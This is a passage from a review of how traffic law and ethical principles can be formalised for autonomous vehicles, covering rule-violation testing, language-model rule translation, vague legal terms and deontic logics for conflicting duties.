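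Sun and colleagues found 60 provisions relevant to autonomous vehicles. They could express 57 as formulas but test only 24, mostly because the simulator lacked features such as railway crossings and arrow signals. LawBreaker first works out the ways each formula can be violated. For example, □((a or b) → c) can fail because a occurs without c or because b occurs without c. It then generates traffic scenes, uses the graded score to measure how close each one comes to a violation, and alters and recombines the most promising scenes.

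Apollo violated 14 of the 24 provisions. Of the generated test cases, 173 ended in accidents, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to a deep learning model in version 6.0, which drove more aggressively. One of the 14 provisions is the green-light provision, whose formula a car can violate only by failing to move, so the number of real legal violations is probably 13. The serious violations included hesitating at a yellow light and then crossing on red, and driving fast in heavy rain and fog. Some of these drives ended without a collision, so a test that counted only collisions would have missed the violations.

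The guided search was only moderately better than generating scenes at random. In all six comparisons it found more of the 82 possible types of violation, by an average of 0.75 to 4.75 types per run. Sun and colleagues reproduced each reported fault at least three times, but they acknowledge that delays between the simulator and the driving software could have caused some of the faults. They gave Apollo the true positions of all objects, so the tests do not cover errors in perception.

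### Formulas written by language models

Writing formulas by hand is slow and requires knowledge of both law and logic. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) used language models to translate traffic rules into MTL. The prompt contained an instruction, a template of the permitted operators and two worked examples, which in one version also showed the reasoning step by step. The researchers ran each translation five times, took the majority answer and compared it with a reference formula from a set of 50 rules they had prepared.

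| Language model | With step-by-step reasoning | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 72.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| StarCoder | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| Falcon-7b | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Bloomz | 22.9% | 10.4% |

The percentages correspond to 48 scored rules, which suggests that the two examples in the prompt were excluded. If so, GPT-4 got 35 of the 48 right. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how accurate current models would be.

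All of GPT-4's formulas were grammatical. Most of its mistakes were wrong logical connectives, followed by wrong predicates, and a parser can't detect either in a well-formed formula. For example, one difficult rule begins "at roundabouts and crossroads", but the correct formula needs "or" because a car can't be at both at once. Only the GPT models translated this "and" as "or".

A single connective or bracket can change what a formula prohibits. German drivers may pass on the right in built-up areas, except on motorways, so the ban on passing on the right needs the condition "(not in a built-up area or on a motorway)" alongside its other conditions. Without the brackets, the usual conventions of logic would make the ban apply on every motorway, even in dense traffic.

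The reference formulas are also open to question. In one worked example, a car should use its turn signal for t seconds before overtaking. The formula requires only that the signal was on at *some* moment during those t seconds, so a single flash would satisfy it. A model that copied this pattern would score as correct. The researchers had also simplified some of the legal text before giving it to the language model. They replaced the duty to drive at a speed that allows constant control of the vehicle with a requirement to stay below a maximum speed, which removed a hard legal question.

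Manas and colleagues intend for a person to correct the tool's output, which seems the right way to use it. The survey describes a more recent system by Cai and colleagues that uses no formula. It retrieves the traffic rules relevant to a scene and uses a language model to interpret them and guide the planner. This system handles regional differences and separates binding law from advice, but engineers have no fixed formula to prove correct or run on recorded drives.

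### Learning permissions from demonstrations and one rule

Another way to avoid writing every formula is to have a program learn which moves are permitted. In the stop-line experiment from *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, the program assigns each possible move a degree of permission between 0 and 1 and flags moves below 0.5. Unlike the temporal formulas, the program represents permission directly.

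The program learned from 300 simulated drivers who always obeyed the hidden norm. In these demonstrations pedestrians crossed only on red, and drivers never hesitated at green. Of the 216 situations in which a car could move, about 81 never occurred, including every one with a green light and a pedestrian less than 3 metres away. The program was therefore also given one written rule, that a car must never be on the crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it, and axiom D from standard deontic logic, which here means that at least one move is always permitted.

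The test used 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the norm. Pedestrians now also stood on or near the crosswalk at green.

| Method | Violations flagged, pedestrian on crosswalk | Violations flagged, pedestrian 1–2 m away | Lawful waits wrongly flagged | Law-abiding drivers wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit only moves seen in the demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
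| Learn from demonstrations alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Learn from demonstrations, then filter by the rule | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Learn from demonstrations, rule and axiom D together | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

Cars in the demonstrations always drove off at green, so the program that learned only from them permitted this even with a pedestrian on the crosswalk. Filtering by the written rule corrected this but left the car with no permitted move in three situations, because no demonstration showed a car waiting at green. Axiom D solved that problem by requiring that some move be permitted, so the car may wait when entering the crosswalk is prohibited.

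Even the best method missed 71 per cent of the violations with a pedestrian one or two metres away, and its results varied widely between training runs. It also wrongly flagged one law-abiding driver in five. In situations close to the demonstrated ones, a simple list of observed moves worked as well as any learned model.

None of the methods learned that a car may wait at a green light when the pedestrian is farther away. The norm permits this, but no driver in the demonstrations did it, and neither the written rule nor axiom D implies it. Because nobody had waited, the program inferred that waiting was prohibited. LawBreaker's formula for Article 38 also treats waiting at a clear green light as a violation, but in that case programmers had turned a permission to go into a duty.

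## Legal terms that resist measurement

A program can check a formula only if it can evaluate every predicate in it, and some legal terms are hard to evaluate even when the sensors work perfectly. Traffic law contains fewer such terms than most other law because, as Prakken explains, people need concrete rules to coordinate safely and efficiently on the road. He counts only three articles of the Dutch Road Traffic Act as open norms, but also finds vague phrases scattered through the more detailed Regulations.

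### Short distances and people who move with difficulty

Article 32 of the Dutch Regulations prohibits drivers from using high beams when they follow another vehicle "at a short distance". The phrase is vague because ten metres is short and 500 metres is not, but no exact distance separates the two. Prakken lists it among the phrases that people find clear, and drivers do dip their lights without measuring the distance. A program, however, needs a numerical threshold. If that threshold is 80 metres, the class of the action changes between 79.9 and 80.1 metres.

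Article 3's duty to keep to the right as much as possible is hard to measure for another reason. Prakken argues that it means as far right as is reasonable in the traffic, which makes the term open-textured, meaning that its application to unforeseen cases is unsettled. If two delivery vans are standing 40 metres apart, a car that has passed the first could physically pull back in before the second, but most drivers would pass both in one movement, and the text doesn't specify whether this is allowed. An exception for a "stationary obstruction" would raise similar questions. It would clearly cover a van being unloaded, but lawmakers may never have thought about a delivery robot waiting in the road for its customer.

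Some clauses state what the law is meant to prevent without specifying the conduct. Article 5 of the Act bans behaviour that causes danger or impedes traffic, or that *may* do so. Nearly any movement of a car may cause some danger, and waiting behind the van may impede somebody, so a program that applied the words literally could label all four candidates prohibited. The program has to predict the effects of each candidate and then decide how much danger or delay violates the article. As Prakken points out, the specific rules in the Regulations answer much of this question, but they do not answer it where Article 5 serves as the fallback.

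Other terms are clear in law but hard for a vehicle to perceive. Drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty, must obey an official's gestures, and must not cut through a motorised funeral procession. A person usually recognises all of these at a glance. Prakken cites a 2014 article in *MIT Technology Review*, in which Gomes reported that Google's car detected pedestrians only as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels. It could avoid hitting a police officer but could not tell that the officer was waving for traffic to stop. That system is long out of date, and better perception software can solve this type of problem, but it cannot determine exactly where a "short distance" ends.

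### The Google car on El Camino Real

The Google car that drove at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone shows how hard such a clause is to apply. On 12 November 2015, a police officer in Mountain View, California, noticed cars backing up behind it in the right lane of El Camino Real (Mountain View Voice, 2015). The officer stopped the car but issued no ticket, according to *A first for Google's self-driving car* in the Los Angeles Times (2015). In a statement printed by Fortune (2015), Google said it had capped the cars' speed at 25 mph for safety because it wanted them to feel "friendly and approachable".

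The Californian rule against impeding "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic" allows a low speed that is necessary for safe operation, because of a gradient, or to comply with the law. When police pulled over a robotic car for driving slowly, everyone knew its speed, but that didn't settle whether it had broken the rule. The Christian Science Monitor's *What happens when a police officer pulls over a robotic car?* described the car as obstructing traffic in violation of the vehicle code. According to a milder police statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times, the officer had wanted to learn how the car chose its speeds and "to educate the operators about impeding traffic".

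Richard Masoner, who writes the blog Cyclelicious, objected that two other lanes had been free for passing and that the area was dangerous for pedestrians (Streetsblog California, 2015). A slow car probably does not impede the normal movement of traffic if drivers can easily change lanes. Google could also have argued that its speed cap was necessary for safe operation, although a general design choice is a weaker justification than a hazard on that particular road. Because there was no ticket to contest, there was no obvious way to bring these arguments before a court.

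Google's engineers had capped the car's speed at 25 mph out of caution, which ruled out most of the actions that would have satisfied the rule against impeding traffic. If the car's software had checked that rule and found a violation, speeding up to 25 mph would hardly have helped, and the car could have complied only by pulling over to let the queue pass.

### What engineers decide when they choose a number

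Dutch drivers must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that they cannot reasonably stop. Suppose a car approaches at 50 km/h and needs half a second to react. It needs 19 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 m/s², and 39 metres if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s². At 30 metres from the light, driving on is therefore prohibited if drivers can reasonably be expected to brake hard, and permitted if they need only brake gently.

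An engineer who enters one of these rates is interpreting the law without a court's approval. Suppose a court would expect drivers to brake at 5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 26 metres. Driving on from 30 metres away would then be unlawful, but the program with the gentle rate would permit it. Driving on from 22 metres away would be lawful, but the program with the hard rate would prohibit it.

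von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, uses the yellow light to contrast human and artificial decisions. A human driver can in principle choose freely each time, whereas an algorithm produces a definite result for every situation. A driver's misjudgment affects one junction, but a badly chosen braking rate will affect every car that runs the software. She also insists that the law takes precedence over technology, so a car must respect every norm that applies to it, whatever its technical limitations. On that view, engineers cannot defend a wrong threshold by saying that the program needed one.

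According to the survey by Manas and colleagues, Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts to make the German "sufficient distance" concrete, using court interpretations and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading. At 100 km/h, that is 50 metres. The simple braking formula with a one-second reaction time requires only 28 metres if both cars travel at that speed and brake equally hard, so a 40-metre gap would satisfy the formula but not the rule of thumb.

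Engineers can also take thresholds from the behaviour of human drivers. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) found that the law gave no values for three quantities needed to monitor highway driving: the minimum distance to other vehicles in a lane change, the minimum time to a collision, and the longest time a car may drive on a lane marking. The paper calculated all three from recorded traffic. It set the lane-change distance at 14 metres, because at that distance the drivers behind slowed down only as a precaution and were not obstructed.

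Manas and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that courts also judge what is reasonable by how people normally behave. That is a good argument for a term like "reasonably", which invites a comparison with ordinary drivers. But recordings also contain bad habits, and a program with thresholds calculated from them would label those habits permitted. The argument also doesn't extend to rules that already contain a number. According to the survey, McLachlan and colleagues allow 5 per cent above the speed limit to match how the police enforce it. Driving at 52 km/h in a 50 km/h zone is still prohibited even if nobody is fined for it, so the tolerance should affect which action the planner chooses, not how the action is labelled.

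### Agreeing on what the words cover

Lawyers and engineers may use the same word for different things. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*, call this the congruence problem. Two interpretations are congruent if every term they share covers exactly the same things in both. In one of their examples, a lawyer takes "vehicle" to include rail vehicles, but an engineer trains the perception software on data without them. The car may then behave unlawfully near a tram.

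Westhofen and colleagues worked with a manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to formalise German rules for highway driving. The lawyers defined each legal term using simpler ones until the team reached things that a car's sensors could plausibly detect. The team identified more than 160 relevant rules and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms. The work required over 600 terms. Fewer than 60 could not be completely defined, about half of them because they were vague legal concepts. Because of these incomplete definitions, the team could completely formalise only 62 per cent of the 111 rules.

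For rules with vague terms, the team wrote two versions, one that detects definite compliance and one that detects definite violations. The German safe-distance rule applies only "as a rule", and the lawyers could not list every exception, but they were sure that convoys were one. Cars moving off after waiting in traffic were another likely exception. The program therefore reports a violation only if the car is too close, is not in a convoy and is travelling faster than 10 m/s. It reports compliance if the gap is large enough or the car is in a convoy. A car that follows too closely at 5 m/s, outside a convoy, meets neither set of conditions, so the program leaves the case undecided.

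This third result exposes uncertainty that a single threshold would hide. During development, engineers can use it to find scenes that need a lawyer's opinion, and on the road the planner can rank candidates that certainly comply above undecided ones. But a car that avoids every undecided action may drive so cautiously that it impedes traffic, as Google's prototype arguably did.

Westhofen and colleagues want lawyers to agree as often as possible when the system judges a scene lawful. They do not expect perfect agreement, and they accept that the system won't be able to judge every scene. They also assume that lawyers agree with one another, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

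### An 80 per cent chance of red

On this account, a term is vague if its application remains unclear even when all the facts are known. Uncertain perception is a different problem, in which the law is clear but a fact is missing. Suppose low sun shines into the camera, and the software calculates an 80 per cent chance that the traffic light is red and a 20 per cent chance that it is green. Driving on is prohibited if the light is red, and permitted if it is green and the junction is clear. The 80 per cent is the probability that driving on is prohibited, not a separate deontic class, and the planner still has to either stop or drive on.

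One way to decide whether to stop is to compare the harm from each mistake. If p is the probability of red, stopping is better when p times the harm of running a red light exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of stopping at green. If running a red light is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1 per cent, so the car stops when the probability of red is 80 per cent, and also when it is 2 per cent. The cut-off cannot be zero, because the software is never certain and the car would stop at every green light. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore decides how many violations to accept. If the software's probabilities are accurate, a car that drives on whenever the chance of red is just under 1 per cent will run a red light about once in a hundred such cases.

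The survey by Manas and colleagues describes another method, conformal prediction, in which the software returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 99 per cent. If the set for a traffic light contains both red and green, a cautious component permits only actions that are lawful under both colours, so the car stops. This method avoids having to assign a number to how bad it is to run a red light, but someone still has to choose how often the set must contain the true answer.

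Engineers make these choices unless the law specifies them. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle travels "legally" if it does so with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", as *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes. This definition gives the cut-off a legal basis but doesn't set its value, and "acceptably" is vague. It also doesn't change which actions are prohibited, permitted or obligatory, because a car that drives through a red light commits an infraction however small the risk seemed beforehand. The same review criticises German regulation for wording that is ambiguous and in places contradictory. Engineers can ask the regulator what the wording means, but it may still take court cases to settle it.

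### Experts, precedents and a digital highway code

Asking lawyers to label scenes is the most direct way to get authoritative classes, although even a lawyer's label is a prediction of what a court would decide. Westhofen and colleagues point out that testing produces too many runs for a lawyer to examine each one, and nobody can consult a lawyer while the car is moving. Experts can define terms and check samples, but software has to extend their judgments to all other cases.

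Judges have interpreted vague terms in past cases, but Prakken doubts that a program that reasons from these precedents would help a car on the road. Some of the best-known programs of this type, such as HYPO and CATO, produce arguments for both sides of a dispute, whereas a car needs one reliable conclusion. Learning statistically from past judgments is an alternative, but it requires a known and stable set of relevant factors, many decided cases and little inconsistency between them. According to Prakken, Dutch case law does not meet these requirements. He sees more use for precedents in development, where engineers can turn them into test scenes.

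For the less vague terms, Prakken suggests that industry and government agree on standards, perhaps using the guidelines by which insurers settle liability among themselves. A standard only has to describe behaviour that certainly complies, not define the term completely. This is easy for high beams, because a car that dips its lights 200 metres behind another vehicle complies whatever the exact limit of "a short distance", and loses little by dipping them early. It is much harder for speed or yellow lights, where caution has its own legal and practical risks.

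Alves and Schwammberger propose a Digital Highway Code, which would rewrite the rules for machines, and demonstrate it with two UK rules on junctions. For Rule 170, their automaton moves from "away from the junction" to "at the junction" when the car comes within a certain distance. It lets the car enter only after checking for pedestrians, other road users and a safe gap. Rule 170 doesn't specify the distance that counts as "at" the junction, the time the checks may take or the size of the gap, and Alves and Schwammberger leave all three open. The distance and the gap depend on factors such as the weather, the road surface and the brakes.

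Legislators could set the numbers with an authority that engineers lack. But they would have to foresee situations that vague wording lets courts deal with later, such as the broken traffic lights and graffiti-covered signs that Alves and Schwammberger mention. Without a further rule for such cases, a car might wait forever. A shared database would at least make the rules easier to update. Manas and colleagues report that the US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype of one for automated vehicles in 2021.

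### Language models that read the law

A language model can read a vague provision without anyone first turning it into a formula. Manas and colleagues warn that such models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions, and that nobody can yet verify them formally. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well Qwen3-8B, a small model, derives duties and prohibitions from Chinese traffic law, and compared several ways of giving it the legal knowledge it needs.

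Their own method starts from a catalogue of 227 scene features, such as "T-intersection". For each feature, they trained a short sequence of numerical inputs that helps the unchanged model determine whether a legal provision concerns that feature. The software then retrieves a provision only if the scene has all the features the provision requires. Finally, the model identifies expressions such as "should" or "not allowed" and sorts the required and forbidden behaviour into two lists.

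The table gives F1 scores, which combine how much of the correct answer a method found with how much of its own answer was correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Matching laws to scene features | Duties | Prohibitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompting | 0.304 | 0.234 | 0.152 |
| Fine-tuning on the law | 0.441 | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Best result from two ordinary retrieval methods | 0.513 | 0.364 | 0.390 |
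| Catalogue of scene features | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.772 |

With plain prompting, the model found 96 per cent of the relevant features, but only 19 per cent of those it named were relevant. For example, it often treated provisions that mention traffic lights as being about intersections. The same model did well on questions from driving-licence exams, so it could recall much of the law, but it could not identify which parts applied to a given scene. The catalogue helped with this. Larger models might do better without the catalogue, but this experiment did not test any.

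The scores for duties and prohibitions measure how many words the model's answer shares with an answer the researchers wrote by hand. This is a weak test of legality. In English, "give way to traffic from the left" and "give way to traffic from the right" share six of their seven words and would score 0.86, higher than the method's average. Jian and colleagues also measured similarity in meaning, on which the method scored 0.590 for duties and 0.695 for prohibitions. No court or traffic authority assessed the answers.

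The method also leaves out parts of the law that affect an action's class. It has no list for explicit permissions, and its published description includes no step for ranking conflicting provisions. If one provision forbids crossing a solid line and another allows it when a van blocks the lane, the prohibition may stay on the list. Searching for "should" would also cause mistakes in the UK, where the Highway Code uses the word for advice.

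Jian and colleagues then used the method in a monitor for 20 autonomous driving systems in a national competition. The cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and 85 per cent crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, which is better evidence for the method than the word scores are.

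Most of these violations involved rules with fairly clear terms, such as the ban on crossing a double solid line. The monitor also reported cars for "sustained" straddling of a dashed line, which required someone to decide how many seconds count as sustained. A language model can find the provision, but the provision may not specify the number. Manas and colleagues describe a safer alternative, in which legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English that software always converts into formulas the same way. The rules would still need thresholds, but lawyers would choose them and could read the sentence in which each one appears.

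## Ethical principles and conflicting duties

A traffic code leaves many actions optional, even when lawyers have settled the meaning of every term. If the car behind the van may lawfully cross the solid line, the code may not specify whether the car should wait for a cyclist who is still far away, or how much extra room to leave. Ethical principles can help with these questions, but they may conflict with the law or with one another. A value-judgment component that uses ethical principles needs a method for combining several judgments of the same action into one label.

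### Ross's prima facie duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave a well-known account of conflicts between duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several prima facie duties, which count for or against an action but can be outweighed. They include keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. Suppose a driver who has promised to meet a friend comes across an accident on the way. The promise is a reason to drive on, and the duty to help is a reason to stop. What the driver ought to do, all things considered, depends on which duty is weightier in that situation. Ross thought the duty not to harm people was generally stricter than the duty to help them, but he gave no complete ranking.

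When a prima facie duty is overridden, it still leaves a further obligation behind, whereas a defeasible traffic rule leaves none when an exception applies. A driver who breaks a promise to a friend in order to help accident victims still owes the friend an explanation. But if an exception lets a car cross a solid line to pass an obstruction, nobody has to apologise for the crossing.

*William David Ross's prima facie duties vis-à-vis Ronald Dworkin's principles of law* (2025) finds similarities in how people apply prima facie duties and legal principles, and compares conflicts between duties with the "hard cases" in which legal principles conflict. Judges have time to weigh such principles, and Ross relied on a person's judgment of each case, but a program has to follow a procedure that somebody specified in advance.

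### Combining separate judgments

Piotr Kulicki and Robert Trypuz designed their "Deontic Machine" to provide such a procedure. *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* combines Ross's theory with a many-valued deontic logic. Statements in this logic are still either true or false, but actions have one of three or four deontic values. Kulicki and Trypuz had worked out the logic in a chapter of *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Roy, Tamminga and Willer (2016).

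The program first classifies an action separately under each source of norms, such as the traffic code or a set of ethical duties. Each result, called a prima facie judgment, is "obligatory", "prohibited" or "neutral" (here equivalent to "optional"). The program then uses a lookup table to combine the judgments two at a time until one remains.

Kulicki and Trypuz offer three tables, which they call pessimistic, optimistic and "in dubio quodlibet" (roughly, "when in doubt, anything goes"). Glavaničová and Pascucci call the last one neutral.

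| Judgments to combine | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obligatory and obligatory | Obligatory | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Obligatory and optional | Obligatory | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Optional and optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Prohibited and optional | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Prohibited and prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
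| Obligatory and prohibited | Prohibited | Obligatory | Conflicting, which counts as optional |

The tables differ only in the last row. Kulicki and Trypuz explain the difference with Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which the king forbids Antigone to bury her brother but divine law requires it. On the pessimistic view, she does wrong whatever she chooses. On the optimistic view, her action is good if it fulfills either obligation. On the neutral view, the two norms cancel each other, so the situation is unregulated and she may do either.

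The neutral treatment needs "conflicting" as a fourth value because the result would otherwise depend on the order in which the program combines the sources. Suppose two sources require an action, a third prohibits it, and the table returns "optional" for a conflict. If the program combines the two requirements first, it gets "obligatory", and adding the prohibition makes the action optional. If it starts with one requirement and the prohibition, it gets "optional", and adding the other requirement makes the action obligatory. With the fourth value, an action that has become conflicting stays conflicting whatever the program adds, so the order no longer matters.

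### A fourth treatment that keeps the conflict

Glavaničová and Pascucci (2020) add a fourth system in *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts*. It also returns "conflicting" when one source requires an action and another prohibits it, but it counts the action as both obligatory and prohibited, and not as optional. In standard deontic logic, such a conflict would make everything obligatory, but in their system it doesn't affect the labels of unrelated actions.

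The system also records the source of each norm and lets programmers rank the sources. When norms from two sources conflict, the combined label is the one from the higher-ranked source, but if neither source ranks higher, the conflict remains.

They object mainly to the neutral system. They compare two situations in which Richard might walk through the centre of Bayreuth. In the first, nothing depends on whether he does, and the walk is neutral. In the second, he has promised to meet his friends there at three o'clock and to meet his supervisor at the university at the same time. The neutral system treats both walks as permitted and not obligatory, although in the second situation Richard has a reason to avoid making such promises again. Glavaničová and Pascucci make a similar point about an engineer testing software for self-driving cars who finds that it sends incompatible instructions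 to the vehicle. The engineer should first report that the instructions are inconsistent, even without knowing how to resolve the conflict.

Glavaničová and Pascucci also object more broadly that a logic should not hide conflicts it cannot solve. This objection applies to the pessimistic and optimistic systems, which output an ordinary "prohibited" or "obligatory" with no sign that another source required the opposite. They do see a use for the neutral system, which can guide people in conflicts they did not cause without blaming them for the outcome.

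The objection is convincing for software under development, where somebody can still change the norms. But a car on the road has to act before anyone can revise them. Its planner needs an instruction as well as a report, and classifying an action as "both obligatory and prohibited" doesn't provide an instruction. A manufacturer could log the conflict for its engineers and use a separate rule to choose the car's action.

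### A stop sign outside a military base

*Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2022) uses an example from Navarro and Rodríguez that is well suited to testing the tables. One local law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, and another forbids them to stop in front of military bases. An agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Stopping there is both required and forbidden, and so is driving on. We assume the legislation gives neither rule priority.

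| Treatment | Stop | Drive on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Optimistic | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Neutral | Optional | Optional |
| Realistic, sources not ranked | Conflicting | Conflicting |
| Realistic, source of the stop-sign rule ranked higher | Obligatory | Prohibited |

The last row is possible only if the rules come from different sources. If a single municipality made both, Glavaničová and Pascucci's ranking of sources doesn't resolve the conflict, and the municipality has to change one rule or add an exception.

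Programmers who use the pessimistic or optimistic table have to combine the judgments for each option separately, because they can't infer the label for driving on from the label for stopping. Under the pessimistic table, stopping is prohibited. In this logic the negation of a prohibited action is obligatory, so driving on would be obligatory. But combining the two judgments of driving on directly makes it prohibited. Kulicki and Trypuz note that negating a combined action differs from combining the negated actions, but a programmer could easily overlook this.

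### What the tables leave out

None of these tables takes account of how much a duty matters. Suppose the car is waiting for the van when an ambulance comes up behind. The duty to make way requires the car to cross into the oncoming lane, but a cyclist is approaching there, and the duty not to harm people prohibits crossing. The optimistic table makes crossing obligatory, which could kill the cyclist. The pessimistic table prohibits it, but would also prohibit crossing if the oncoming lane were empty, because the rule against crossing a solid line would have the same weight as the duty not to harm people. Ross would expect the driver to weigh the duties differently in the two cases.

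*Doing the right things*, an earlier paper by Kulicki and Trypuz, describes a version that allows for weights. When an action has a good part and a bad part, its table returns a set of possible results. The action as a whole may be good, neutral or bad, depending on how good the one part is and how bad the other is. This is closer to Ross, but the table doesn't specify how to measure the two parts, so a programmer would still have to supply a method.

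The 2016 chapter also leaves open how to judge an action that one source explicitly permits and another prohibits. This gap would be serious if programmers entered each traffic rule as a separate source. The permission to pass an obstruction does not require the car to cross the line, so the program would record crossing as "optional" under that rule. Combining this with the prohibition on crossing would give "prohibited" in all three tables, and the exception would have no effect. Programmers should therefore apply the legal priority rules first and enter only the resulting legal label in the table.

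Ranking sources can also cause a relevant duty to be ignored. Suppose the traffic code ranks above a set of ethical duties and has no rule about driving through a puddle next to a pedestrian. The code then labels the action "optional", while the ethical duties prohibit soaking the pedestrian. In Glavaničová and Pascucci's system, the higher source determines the combined label even when that label is "optional", so driving through the puddle is optional despite the ethical duty. To avoid this, a programmer could use the ethical duties to classify actions that the law leaves optional.

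### Wright's case for putting public law first

Wright uses Immanuel Kant's distinction between two kinds of moral duty to argue that the law should take priority. Duties of right are those that others may rightfully enforce, such as the duty to keep a contract. Duties of virtue, such as the duty to help others, are not enforceable because people can reasonably disagree about what they require in a particular case. Wright concludes that machines should conform to duties of right before anyone's ethical principles apply.

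The main reason is equality. If two people disagree about their rights, neither has the authority to impose a private judgment, however well-meaning, on the other. Only public institutions that act for everyone can settle the dispute. A manufacturer that programs its own ethical view into a car would impose that view on pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to it.

Wright also argues that duties of right are better suited to machines. They concern outward behaviour, not motives, so a car can fulfil them without understanding why they matter. They are also more precise. For example, a statute requiring drivers to assist at the scene of an accident is easier to apply than a general duty to help people.

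On Wright's account, popular opinion is not a substitute for public law. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about unavoidable crashes, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Most preferred to spare more people over fewer, but most also preferred to spare younger people over older ones and people of higher status over those of lower status. Wright considers it immoral for a car to act on the status preference, because doing so would fail to respect people as equals.

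The argument also explains a difference between two well-known thought experiments. In the first, a driver can turn a runaway trolley away from five people toward one, and about 90 per cent of people would do so. In the second, somebody can save the five by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and about 90 per cent would refuse. According to Wright, pushing the man would violate a right that the law has already settled, whereas the duty to rescue the five is only ethical. The trolley driver, however, has legal duties to both the five and the one, because anyone who drives a vehicle has a prior duty to drive it safely toward everyone. The law itself therefore has to resolve the conflict, and its solution may differ between jurisdictions, provided that it respects everyone's equal freedom.

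### Objections to putting the law first

Wright's claim about precision is stronger than traffic law supports. Duties not to cause danger or impede traffic are enforceable, yet a program can't apply them without considerable judgment. Courts can settle the meaning of a vague but enforceable duty, as Wright could reply, but engineers have to choose a threshold before any court rules on it.

Another difficulty is that Wright's theory explains who should resolve a conflict between duties better than it explains what a vehicle should do in the meantime. Wright holds that neither of two contradictory legal duties is rightfully enforceable until a legislature or court resolves the conflict, but a car in front of the military base has to stop or drive on immediately. For the trolley driver, Wright suggests minimising the number of rights violated as a fallback, but then doubts whether justice allows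 anyone to violate one person's rights to avoid violating five people's.

Wright objects to many-valued logics that tolerate contradictions. In Wright's view, a logic should be able to describe contradictory rules in a legal code but must not accept contradictory instructions as the final result. Defeasible logics largely meet this requirement because they draw a conclusion from conflicting rules only after the rules are ranked. Wright still leans toward logics of belief revision, in which lawmakers explicitly change the rules until they are consistent, rather than logics that rank conflicting rules and leave them in place.

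This objection affects the four systems differently. The neutral system returns a consistent instruction, that the car may do either, but it does so by dropping both duties. The realistic system keeps the contradiction in its output, but its purpose is to show people which norms they need to revise, and Wright wants that too.

Putting the law first also leaves many decisions to ethical principles. The law might permit the car to pass a cyclist with 1.5 metres of clearance, and an ethical principle could favour two metres or waiting. Using the principle to choose among optional actions takes away nobody's rights. An ethical principle that prohibits something lawful restricts only the manufacturer's own car, so it is less objectionable than one that requires the car to put somebody at risk. But even an extra prohibition can affect others, as when an overcautious car delays the traffic behind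 it.

### Who chooses the principles

Philosophers disagree about whether every car should follow the same ethical principles. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) discusses whether everyone should have the same "ethics settings", which determine how a car distributes harm in an unavoidable crash. Bracanović's *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice* criticises the widespread beliefs that these settings should be mandatory and that they should treat passengers and pedestrians impartially by saving whichever side has more people. Paulo and Kirchmair, by contrast, argue that the public must decide whom cars save in such dilemmas, in a book reviewed in *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025).

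The case for letting owners choose their car's settings is strongest when they bear the consequences themselves, such as a longer journey so that the car can leave cyclists more room. It is weaker when a setting moves risk from the passengers to people outside the car, who have no say in it. Mandatory settings would also stop owners from choosing whichever setting protects them best, which many might do even if they would prefer everybody's car to be impartial.

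Germany has tried to settle part of this question publicly. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the Federal Ministry of Transport published twenty rules for automated and connected driving. Several of them concern crashes that the car can no longer avoid:

- Protecting human life takes priority over protecting animals and property.
- The car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
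- Nobody may offset victims against one another, although general programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- Those who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The commission also stated that programmers cannot standardise genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, in a way that is ethically beyond question.

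The priority of life over property translates easily into a label. If the car can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a parked van, the rule favours hitting the van. The ban on personal features applies to the predicates used to judge a manoeuvre rather than to the manoeuvre itself, since the same swerve could be acceptable for another reason. A value-judgment component must therefore not contain a condition such as "the pedestrian is over 70" when it compares potential victims. Engineers can check this by changing the age of a simulated pedestrian and testing whether the label changes. A changed label doesn't always mean the ban was broken, because a car may legitimately slow down near a child who might run into the road, which reduces a risk without valuing one life above another.

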